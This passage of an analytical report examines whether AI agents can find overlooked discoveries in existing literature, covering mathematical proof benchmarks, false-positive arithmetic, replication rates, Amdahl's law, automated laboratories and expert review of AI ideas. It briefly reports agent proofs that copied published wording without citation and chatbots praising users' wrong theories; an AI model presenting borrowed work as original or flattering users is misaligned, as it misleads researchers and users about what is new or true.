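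The results so far are poor. 张 reports that an independent researcher trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that led to quantum theory and relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But it mostly failed, even though the researcher had supplied Einstein's elevator thought experiment, the step that Zahavy thinks a language model could not take.

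This is weak evidence against modern agents, because a failure may only show that the 1930 model is too small to do physics. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, far fewer of both than today's leading models, and too little text survives from the period to match their training data.

### Problems whose answers nobody has published

Another way to prevent leakage is to use results that scientists have obtained but not yet published, as Penadés did with Co-Scientist. Du and Chung's Station provided a similar test by accident. Its agents studied how one language model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated data, and some of their findings closely matched papers published after the agents' training had ended. People picked out the interesting findings afterwards, so we can't calculate a hit rate.

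Mathematicians have made this kind of test systematic. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten problems from their own research. They had solved all ten but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in talks. They kept the published solutions encrypted until 13 February, so an agent searching the internet before then could not have found the answers.

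Nobody formally graded this first round. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that at least five of the ten proofs by OpenAI's internal model were probably correct. OpenAI at first believed a sixth was also correct, but later withdrew that claim. Its researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts, so the result does not show how many problems the model would have solved alone.

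The organisers ran the later rounds themselves, without human help for the agents, and recruited about 30 experts to grade each one:

| Round | Best single system | OpenAI's model alone |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | No official score | At least 5 of 10, by OpenAI's estimate |
| June 2026 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| October 2026 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that calls an AI model many times and checks the model's work, was the best system in both graded rounds. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's October run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Each October problem was solved by at least one system. Both leading systems could search the web, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), but that matters less when the answers aren't online.

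Closely related papers can still reveal much of a solution. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that systems did best when a problem resembled one in the literature. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem, and several solutions borrowed wording from that proof without citing it. Adapting an old proof is a legitimate success for a search of existing literature, but the missing citation would make the result look more original than it was.

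These problems also all have short solutions, at most 12 pages each for the October set, and a search for new results can't count on that. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, removed that assurance by testing five AI models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a formal proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the others solved none. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they were probably harder than First Proof's, and some may be beyond existing methods. Still, a score on solved problems is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed on unsolved ones.

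### What a backtest cannot show

Even a backtest with no leakage measures only how well a system's ideas match what people went on to do, so a good idea that nobody tests counts as a miss. Biologists needed 20 years to find out what the CRISPR repeats were for. If a system had worked it out in 1988, a year after the first report, any backtest with a ten-year window would have counted its answer as a miss.

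This problem is especially awkward for latent breakthroughs, because they are ideas that people have overlooked. Scientists will happen to test fewer predictions from a system that is better at finding what everybody misses, so that system may score lower. Rangelov's 23 untested predictions could include the best of the 60 or the worst, and reading more of the later literature won't show which. Finding out requires a prospective trial, in which somebody deliberately tests the predictions.

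The opposite error is to reward a system for following a trend, as the test of the thermoelectric ranking may have done. A fair backtest would compare each system with a rule that extends current trends and give more credit for predictions that the rule ranks low.

### Do agents pass?

In mathematics, agents have already drawn new results from existing literature. The First Proof answers followed from published mathematics but nobody had posted them, so each was a small latent result. By October the best agent had found nine of the ten. The agents were given well-chosen questions for the problems they solved, but the proofs of late 2026 show that agents can also settle questions whose answers nobody knew.

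The tests in other sciences so far neither support nor refute the claim. The 4,760 advances include many that nobody could have predicted from the existing literature alone. In FIRE-Bench and EurekaBench, agents could run new experiments, so their scores reflect skill at designing experiments as much as at combining existing knowledge. Rangelov's backtest had the right design for the question, but its model's training data may have included the answers.

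A more informative backtest would include only discoveries that scientists made by combining or reanalysing published work, such as BenevolentAI's choice of baricitinib for COVID-19. It would use models trained before those discoveries and count how many false candidates came with each true one. Researchers could build the first test set by taking the advances that Wu's team has already collected and discarding any that needed a new measurement.

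## How many candidates would be false, and how fast could the rest be tested?

A test that is right most of the time can still pass far more false candidates than true ones if true ones are rare enough. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a candidate that passes the test is true. It can be calculated from three numbers: the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that are true; the test's power, which is the chance that a true candidate passes; and its false-positive rate, which is the chance that a false one passes.

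### The positive predictive value

The formula divides the true candidates that pass by all the candidates that pass:

PPV = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose agents propose 100,000 candidates, of which 1 in 1,000 is true. Biologists test them all in the laboratory with a power of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which are common targets when scientists plan an experiment. On average, 80 of the 100 true candidates and 4,995 of the 99,900 false ones would pass, so about 1.6 percent of the 5,075 passing candidates would be true.

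A second test helps a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that a false candidate that passed the first test is no more likely than other false candidates to pass the second.

| | True candidates left | False candidates left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| After one test | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| After two tests | 64 | 250 | 20% |
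| After three tests | 51 | 12 | 80% |

A true candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing each test and a false one has a 5 percent chance, so each pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 16. But requiring three passes would reject nearly half of the true candidates.

A better first test would also help, but only if it rejected more false candidates. Raising the power to 100 percent would lift the PPV only from 1.6 to 2 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent would lift it to 44 percent. This problem hardly arises in mathematics, because a proof checker almost never accepts a false proof and takes very little compute to run.

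The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. When an expert asks a narrow question, as Peltz did about liver scarring, perhaps one candidate in ten is true. A single test then gives a PPV of 64 percent. For a blind search through Swanson's A–B–C chains, the base rate may be closer to 1 in 10,000, and even three independent tests would give a PPV of only 29 percent.

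### Tests that fail together

Many second tests are not independent. If a pattern arose by chance in a dataset, it will still be there when another agent analyses the same dataset with slightly different code. Suppose half of the 4,995 false candidates pass again for this reason. Even if all 80 true ones also pass, the PPV rises only to 3 percent, compared with 20 percent for an independent test. Holding back part of the data for the second test guards against chance patterns, but not against a fault that runs through the whole dataset, such as one caused by a badly calibrated instrument.

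An agent might also draw a false candidate from a flawed paper, and a second agent might then "confirm" it by finding that paper and three reviews that cite it, even though all four papers rest on the same evidence. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that agreement between language models cannot establish an idea if the models share training data and tend to fail in the same ways.

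All the candidates on a list can also depend on one mistaken assumption. If agents propose 200 drugs that lower a certain protein, and the protein turns out to be a by-product of the disease rather than a cause, all 200 may fail. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some laboratory capacity for experiments that could overturn such shared assumptions. Here, a good experiment on whether the protein causes the disease would be more useful than a test of any single drug.

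A second test is more independent if different people run it, using new samples and a different way of measuring. Robin's follow-up tests, run by the same team, met only part of this standard.

### Many analyses of the same data

The 5 percent false-positive rate holds only if the analyst runs one analysis, chosen in advance. An analyst working with stored data can run many, because they can drop outliers or keep them, adjust for age or not, and split the patients into groups in dozens of ways.

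The best recent evidence on how much these choices matter comes from SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers checked published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts received the same data and question, and each chose how to answer it. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 34 percent of the new analyses gave the original result within a narrow margin. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74 percent of the analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24 percent, and found the opposite effect in 2 percent.

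These analysts had no particular reason to want a positive result, but developers set a discovery agent to look for one, and it can run hundreds of analyses overnight. If it tries ten independent analyses of each candidate and keeps the best, the chance that a false candidate passes rises from 5 percent to 40 percent. About 40,000 of the 99,900 false candidates would then pass, and the PPV would be at most 0.25 percent. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so the increase in false positives would be smaller, but it could still be large.

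The standard remedy is to fix the analysis before seeing the data, or to report every analysis and correct for how many there were. Outsiders can check this only if the developers keep records. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of 24 research systems came with code, but only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. So for most of these systems, outsiders cannot count the attempts behind a reported success.

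SCORE also found that much of the original data isn't available, which is a more basic obstacle to discovery from stored data. The team could obtain data for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Researchers who had both the original data and the code reproduced 91 percent of results at least approximately. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, the figure fell to 38 percent. An agent that assembles its own dataset from public records is in the same position as researchers who had to rebuild theirs.

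### Errors in the source papers

An agent that draws on the literature also picks up its mistakes. To see how common these are, other SCORE researchers tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, mostly on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports that they succeeded with 55 percent of the claims, or 49 percent when counted by paper. Small samples in the replications were not the main reason for the failures, since the typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

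The replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions, which gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false, because the effect may exist only under certain conditions.

Biomedicine, where most literature-based discovery takes place, doesn't appear more reliable. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated published experiments that used three common methods, two for measuring cells and gene activity and one for testing rodent behaviour. Of the 47 experiments with at least one valid replication, between 15 and 45 percent were successfully replicated, depending on the criterion. The New York Times (2026) describes two earlier projects with similar results. One reproduced 39 of 100 psychology findings, and the other reproduced the results of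 fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments.

An A–B–C chain holds only if both links are right. If each link comes from one paper with a 50 percent chance of holding up, both will hold up about a quarter of the time. If the base rate of 1 in 1,000 was estimated by assuming every source paper was correct, the real rate would be nearer 1 in 4,000, and three independent tests would give a PPV of about 50 percent instead of 80. Links that many groups have confirmed are more reliable, but they are also more obvious.

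Published effects also tend to be too large, which matters even when the claim is true. In SCORE, the typical correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. In the simplest case, where A affects C only through B, the correlation between A and C is the product of the correlations for the two links. Two correlations of 0.25 give about 0.06, while two of 0.10 give 0.01, about a sixth as much. An agent could therefore find a real connection that is far too weak to help a patient.

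It would help if agents could recognise unreliable papers and skip them. SCORE's teams built three automated systems for predicting which claims would replicate, and none was consistently effective. Today's agents may do better, but their predictions need testing before anybody relies on them.

### Amdahl's law

Even a list of excellent candidates would leave the question of speed. The engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much faster a whole task becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction f of the time goes on one part, and that part becomes s times faster, then:

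overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If a ten-month project spends three months finding an idea and seven testing it, an agent that finds ideas 100 times faster cuts the first three months to about a day. The project then takes 7.03 months, which is 1.4 times faster. Finding the idea instantly would save only about one more day. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar example from chip design, in which a stage that takes 20 percent of the time becomes 20 times faster, but the whole process speeds up by less than a quarter.

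Thirty percent is probably too high. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, asked eight senior biomedical researchers how long each stage of a major project had taken. The projects lasted six years on average. Of their combined time, reading the literature and forming a hypothesis took 9 percent, experiments took 27 percent, and getting the paper published took 19 percent. If f is 9 percent, producing ideas 100 times faster would make the whole process only 1.1 times as fast.

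AI can help with more than ideas. If it made every stage 100 times faster except experiments, ethics approval and publication, the same eight projects would have finished about twice as fast. Eight projects are a small sample, and researchers have to wait for the experiments, but not for publication, to learn whether they were right.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to science as a whole and finds a limit of a tenfold speedup, assuming that 10 percent of the work cannot be accelerated. The paper treats human insight as that 10 percent and includes running assays in the work that AI can accelerate. The claim about latent breakthroughs assumes nearly the opposite, that insight becomes fast. Both assumptions could be right in different fields, and the limit depends on whichever part stays slow.

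### Better candidates or faster ones

Most experiments fail, and choosing better candidates would mean fewer failures and so less total work, which Amdahl's law assumes is fixed. An agent that has read the whole literature could save years of laboratory time this way, even if it took as long as a human to come up with each idea.

Suppose each test takes as long as the ten-month project, one idea in ten is true, and the laboratory tests one idea at a time without error. Each success would then take ten attempts on average, or 100 months.

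| | Share of ideas that are true | Months per attempt | Months per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Ideas 100 times faster | 10% | 7.03 | 70 |
| Better ideas, no faster | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Better and faster ideas | 20% | 7.03 | 35 |
| Faster but slightly worse ideas | 7% | 7.03 | 100 |

Doubling the base rate saves more time than generating ideas 100 times faster. A rise from 10 to about 14 percent would be enough to match that speedup. As the last row shows, a small fall in quality would cancel the whole benefit of speed.

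So the strongest case for agents depends on whether they raise the base rate, and there is little evidence either way. The comparison of Co-Scientist with Peltz involved too few targets to tell. In a test DeBardeleben describes, automatic ranking was far from reliable even on hypotheses that scientists had already published.

An agent could also raise the base rate by proposing safer ideas, but few of the successes would be breakthroughs.

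### Are tests falling behind?

Many scientists already report that hypotheses are accumulating faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

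Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44 percent thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time verifying its output. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

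A growing backlog could be good or bad. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year will still test ten if its supply rises from ten to a hundred, so it gains only if it can pick a better ten. The survey doesn't show whether laboratories do this, because it did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. He suspects that many are worth considering, but about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

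Google DeepMind, which develops such systems, writes that in most disciplines the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is "widening, not closing".

A randomised trial provides stronger evidence than a survey, since it doesn't depend on scientists' impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 social scientists received free access to a coding agent and a control group did not. After six months, the scientists with access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is short for a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. Yet much of this research needs no laboratory, which suggests that slow experiments with cells and chemicals are not the only reason faster steps don't quickly become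 finished work.

Expectations are much higher than this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, though its sample came from scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academics. In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), economists at Anthropic model how far output might rise. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would be about twice today's with current AI, and up to 15 or 16 times today's if AI took over every step that isn't physical. These figures are scenarios rather than forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

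### Rentosertib's timetable

The drug rentosertib illustrates Amdahl's law. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose a target and design a molecule for pulmonary fibrosis, or scarring of the lungs. Hebenstreit and colleagues report that it took 18 months to get from discovery to a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with at least five or six years by the usual route. Rentosertib is a new molecule, so it isn't a latent breakthrough, but a cure found in old papers would face many of the same tests.

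Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021 and dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole path would then take ten to eleven years, compared with fourteen to fifteen with the slower start. AI made the first stage more than three times faster, but it would make the whole path about 1.4 times faster.

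Saving four years matters a lot to patients with a fatal disease. A repurposed drug could reach patients even sooner, as baricitinib did in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What automated laboratories can shorten

If testing is the bottleneck, robots are an obvious way to speed it up. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at half a day each, would have taken nearly a year. Another system isolates 2,000 colonies of microbes an hour, more than twenty times the usual rate.

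Automation saves time mostly by running many experiments at once and working through the night. The individual steps are often not much quicker. One robotic system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Logistics also affect the speed. A protein engineering project with automated testing took six months, including shipping delays, but its developers thought it could take one to two weeks if the system ran continuously.

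Robots can't hurry the biology. A researcher who wants to know how patients are doing three months after treatment has to wait three months. Hebenstreit and colleagues separate out this waiting time:

total time = (compressible time / speed-up) + non-compressible time

Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of waiting for biological processes. If thinking became 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, including the three months of waiting. Seven of the eight researchers they consulted thought a 25-fold speedup for experiments was too optimistic.

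Automated laboratories also suit only some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they handle "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that animal experiments are much harder. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised, and less in research that depends on field campaigns or unique observations, such as a single supernova. They are also expensive. According to Google DeepMind, the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them.

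A fast test is also of little use if it has a high false-positive rate, because it only produces false discoveries sooner. The developers of A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, reported that it had made dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them.

Robots are best suited to the first round of testing, when the list is longest. At 86 experiments a day, the chemistry system would need a little over three years to test 100,000 candidates once, and ten such systems would need about four months. One person doing the same work by hand would need more than a century.

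In medicine, however, the final test is a clinical trial. In the original example, 314 candidates would remain after two rounds of laboratory tests, and 250 of them would be false. No drug company could run 314 trials with those odds. One more independent laboratory test would cut the list to about 64 candidates, 51 of them true. Automated laboratories could therefore spare patients and doctors about 250 trials, although they can't make the remaining trials shorter.

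## What can domain experts judge, and where do they err?

Automated tests can shorten a list of candidates, but people still have to decide which ones to test and what the results mean. Expert review involves at least five tasks: spotting errors, judging whether an idea is promising and important, remembering unpublished results, choosing the experiment that would settle the question, and interpreting the outcome. Experts have proved much more reliable at some of these tasks than at others.

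### Spotting errors

Errors should be relatively easy to identify, since a statement either matches the record or doesn't. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, using a paper that an AI system had written about protein mutations. They inserted 36 misstatements that the system's code or logs contradicted, excluding any they considered easy to find. Eight people each had an hour to look for errors. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the system's full records and an "audit agent", a language model that searches those records to answer a reviewer's questions.

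| | Paper and code only | With the audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues report that the aided group found 14 times as many valid errors as the unaided group. That ratio is correct, but the unaided group found only one valid error, and a second would have halved the ratio. The study also barred that group from using any AI tool, so it can't show whether an ordinary chatbot with access to the code would have helped as much.

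Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer missed more than 32 of the 36 errors, which is more worrying than the ratio. The reviewers had only an hour, but many real reviewers are also short of time.

Access to records seems to matter a lot. In a separate test, a language model was asked to find the false claims in lists of 50, half of which the researchers had corrupted. It scored 0.965 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, when it had the system's records, and only 0.268 when it didn't. A human expert who has only the final report is in much the same position as the model without records. Most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined leave reviewers in that position, because they come without random seeds or logs. Only 38 percent of the systems report any method for checking novelty.

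Some errors leave the records consistent, and only knowledge of the field exposes them. In one project, the system had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all those starting with "CD" became one family, but those letters reflect a naming convention, not ancestry. The code ran without an error message. A computational biologist was directing the project, but experts are unlikely to catch a mistake in a file they never open, and this one was found only in a later audit.

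### Predicting which ideas will work

Judging an idea before anybody has tested it is harder. The best evidence comes from two studies led by Chenglei Si at Stanford University. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed those ideas and an AI's without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

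In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the team randomly assigned some of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

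The fall in novelty scores is odd, because carrying out an idea doesn't make it less novel. The researchers may have had to change the ideas to get them to work, or the first reviewers may have partly scored how exciting the ideas sounded. Either way, the experts' first impressions favoured the wrong group. The studies cover one field and the AI models of 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today.

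A more recent study shows how little experts agree at this stage. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had ten researchers judge proposals for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The ten had between six months and four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of the researchers in the other pair, which by chance would happen half the time:

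| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't improve agreement among experts overall. It helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterward, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. In the rest, one expert's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

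For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with that researcher's choice on an estimated 77 percent of these pairs, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 was barely above chance, and no other model was clearly above it. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

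The models erred partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

The 77 percent measures only agreement with a colleague, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That criticism is fair if the study is meant to measure what experts can do at their best, but it is less serious if the aim is to learn what happens when experts have to get through a long list.

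The models look better in two other studies. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas blind, and their scores correlated at 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, while the three best AI judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

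The second comparison makes the AI judges look slightly better than they are. An average of two people's scores is less noisy than either person's, so a third expert of the same quality would correlate with it at about 0.63. Both studies also drew their ideas from several systems of varying quality, whereas in TASTE one model wrote all the proposals and the researchers had already discarded the weak ones. Agreeing that a good idea beats a bad one is easier than ranking two decent ones, which may explain why both experts and models did worse on TASTE.

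What the experts agreed on least in *InsightPro* was soundness. For anyone looking for true candidates, that is an unfortunate place to disagree.

### Judging importance

A paper's importance takes years to show, so researchers often use citations as a substitute. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 720,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had far more citations than the other. Given only titles, abstracts and dates, the model picked the more cited paper in about 83 percent of test pairs, and did equally well on papers from the year after its training data ended.

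So an AI can predict what a research community will notice, at least when the difference is large. That doesn't show it can recognise a breakthrough the community would overlook. A paper on a fashionable subject will attract citations whether or not its main claim is true. Galois's work would have looked like a failure by this measure for years. A judge trained on citations may therefore be biased against latent breakthroughs.

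In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six language models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which then reviewed some of the proposals alongside real 2026 papers. The experts rated the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals that didn't resemble any human paper did worst.

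*IdeaTaste* interprets this last result as a sign of weak directions rather than missed opportunities. That is probably right for most of them, but the result would look the same if experts preferred ideas like those their colleagues were already pursuing. Distinguishing these explanations requires carrying out some of the ideas that the experts disliked.

### Remembering what nobody published

Experts can know of results that no search will find, such as a failed experiment or the DNA repeats that Mestre's team had not published. Often the only way to learn of them is to ask an expert.

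Experts can also check a claim immediately against their own unpublished data. Ai2 describes a group of students who were trying to insert a light-sensitive segment into proteins so that light would switch them on. The AutoDiscovery system suggested that the working designs held the segment at a few strong points rather than many weak ones. The pattern held in every design the students had already tested in the laboratory. They had confirmed the suggestion, but they also found that it wasn't very new, because it matched a long-established principle of protein binding.

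Nobody has measured how often experts know of a relevant unpublished result, but their knowledge of published work is patchy. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of their researchers' discussions and attributed 9 percent of the disagreements to one person not knowing about earlier research. An expert never having heard of an idea is therefore only weak evidence that it is new. A specific account of a failed attempt, such as "We tried this in 2019 and the cells died", is much more useful, especially if the expert can find the lab notebook.

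### Choosing the test and reading the result

Choosing the right experiment may be what experts do best, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Queen and colleagues compared two runs of their system on the same task, predicting how mutations change what a protein does. In one run, the system chose its own hypotheses. In the other, a scientist experienced in protein modelling chose or edited them between rounds. The median correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.551 with the scientist and 0.531 without, and the run with the scientist did better on 134 of 217 datasets.

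That gain is small, and the scientist may not be responsible for all of it, because that run also used a stronger AI model for much of its coding. The task was also easy to direct. Everybody already knew what counted as success, so the scientist didn't have to decide which question to ask.

People who worked with the system on more open questions say they contributed more. An economist used it to study home insurance in census data, which can show who pays more but seldom why. The system kept trying to draw causal conclusions, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. The computational biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student who carried out well-defined analyses competently but needed help with direction. These are the impressions of people who worked on the project, but they fit the FIRE-Bench results, in which agents did worst when they had to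 design a control.

Results can be hard to interpret, even for experts. In the biology project, the system reported that a class of genes connected to autoimmune disease was rich in promising drug targets. But well-studied genes have longer database entries, which makes them more likely to look like drug targets. Only one of the associations remained after a later analysis accounted for this. A person has to know how a database was filled to think of that explanation.

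Experts who analyse the same data independently usually agree. In the SCORE programme, analysts reached the original paper's conclusion in 74 percent of their analyses. Expert agreement on untested proposals is much lower, close to random, although the two results measure different things. This suggests that experts' time is better spent evaluating results than giving first impressions of ideas.

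In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from work that had not yet been published, to test whether the results would satisfy the original researchers, who knew the problems best. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the verdicts show that working code and completed experiments may still not amount to an acceptable answer.

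The original researchers were good judges because they had already thought hard about what would count as an answer. But they also had their own answers, so they may have marked down work that took a different approach. A second panel that knew the field but not the original study could have shown how much this affected their judgments.

### Breakthroughs made with a chatbot

Experts also receive a growing number of theories that people outside their field have developed in long conversations with a chatbot. A 2025 LessWrong forum post addressed to these people, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, argues that many more of them have been fooled than have made a real discovery, so even those who feel certain should check.

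A chatbot's encouragement is very weak evidence. If one such theory in 10,000 is right, and a chatbot praises 95 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones, its praise raises the chance that a theory is right from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,400. The real rates are unknown, but the best models could barely predict which safety proposals experts would prefer, and Sternlicht's team found that small changes in a prompt can reverse a model's verdict on novelty. A user who has spent weeks telling the chatbot how important the theory is has changed the prompt much more than that.

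A theory deserves suspicion if only the chatbot that helped write it has checked it, if it depends on terms made up during the conversation, or if its author can't name an observation that would disprove it. Long equations are no reassurance, since a model can produce them as easily as prose.

The LessWrong post suggests first asking for criticism from a different model, in a fresh conversation with no memory of the earlier ones. This takes little effort and may expose an obvious mistake, but the theory could still be wrong even if the model finds no fault. The theory's author should then write down, in plain language and no more than a page, what the theory predicts that existing theories don't. If the prediction concerns existing data, the author can test it on data that wasn't used to form the theory. If it is a theorem, a formal proof would settle whether it is true.

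Nobody seems to have counted how many such theories experts receive, but there are figures for papers in general. In November 2026, the public list of submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, contained 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 for earlier editions. Most of the authors are presumably specialists, so amateurs are only part of the problem. The organisers now require a video in which an author explains the work, a rule aimed at anyone, with or without a doctorate, who submits a paper they don't understand.

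Rejecting outsiders altogether would be a mistake. Swanson was an information scientist, not a neurologist, when he proposed the link between magnesium and migraine. A neurologist could check his work one step at a time, unlike most amateur theories, because he cited the papers behind each connection.

### Do experts reject what threatens them?

Critics of expert review worry most about ideas that contradict what a field believes. This concern is reasonable even for experts with no reputation to defend. For example, a mistaken assumption probably delayed Penadés's team in explaining how its bacterial elements spread.

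An expert's record of correct rejections doesn't show whether they can recognise a good unconventional idea. If only one such idea in 10,000 is right, an expert who rejects them all unread will be right 99.99 percent of the time without exercising any judgment. Researchers have to look at what happened to the good ideas, as historians have done with Galois.

However, what critics call a framework is mostly a large body of results that a new idea has to fit. The biologist who objects to grouping genes by the first letters of their names also relies on one. Most ideas that contradict well-tested results are wrong, and experts would be doing their job badly if they evaluated each one from scratch.

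Experts can also rate ideas too highly. Fluent writing is the usual explanation, and the experts in *IdeaTaste* found that the AI's proposals came closest to human papers in presentation, so polish has become a poor sign of quality. But fluency can't fully explain the reviewers' enthusiasm in Si's first study, because that team had used a language model to put all the ideas into the same style. The ideas themselves must have seemed better than they were. A proposal that describes a plausible mechanism is persuasive even in plain prose, and it doesn't have to mention the reasons it might fail.

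A stake in the result can bias an expert for or against calling a finding new. Developers want their system to succeed, and a scientist whose laboratory has spent two years on a candidate doesn't want to hear that it was already known. A rival who has the same finding unpublished has every reason to say so. The rival may also be the only person who knows about the earlier work, so excluding everyone with a stake would be foolish. It is better to have them supply evidence, such as dated files and records of failed experiments, and to let others judge whether the finding is new.

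### What blinding and more raters can repair

Blinding prevents a judge from favouring or penalising a source. In a review of ideas, the organisers hide who or what proposed each idea and put them all in the same format. In a laboratory, a colleague can label the dishes with codes so that the person measuring the cells doesn't know which ones received the drug. Coding the dishes takes little effort, and it protects the stage at which experts are most useful from bias.

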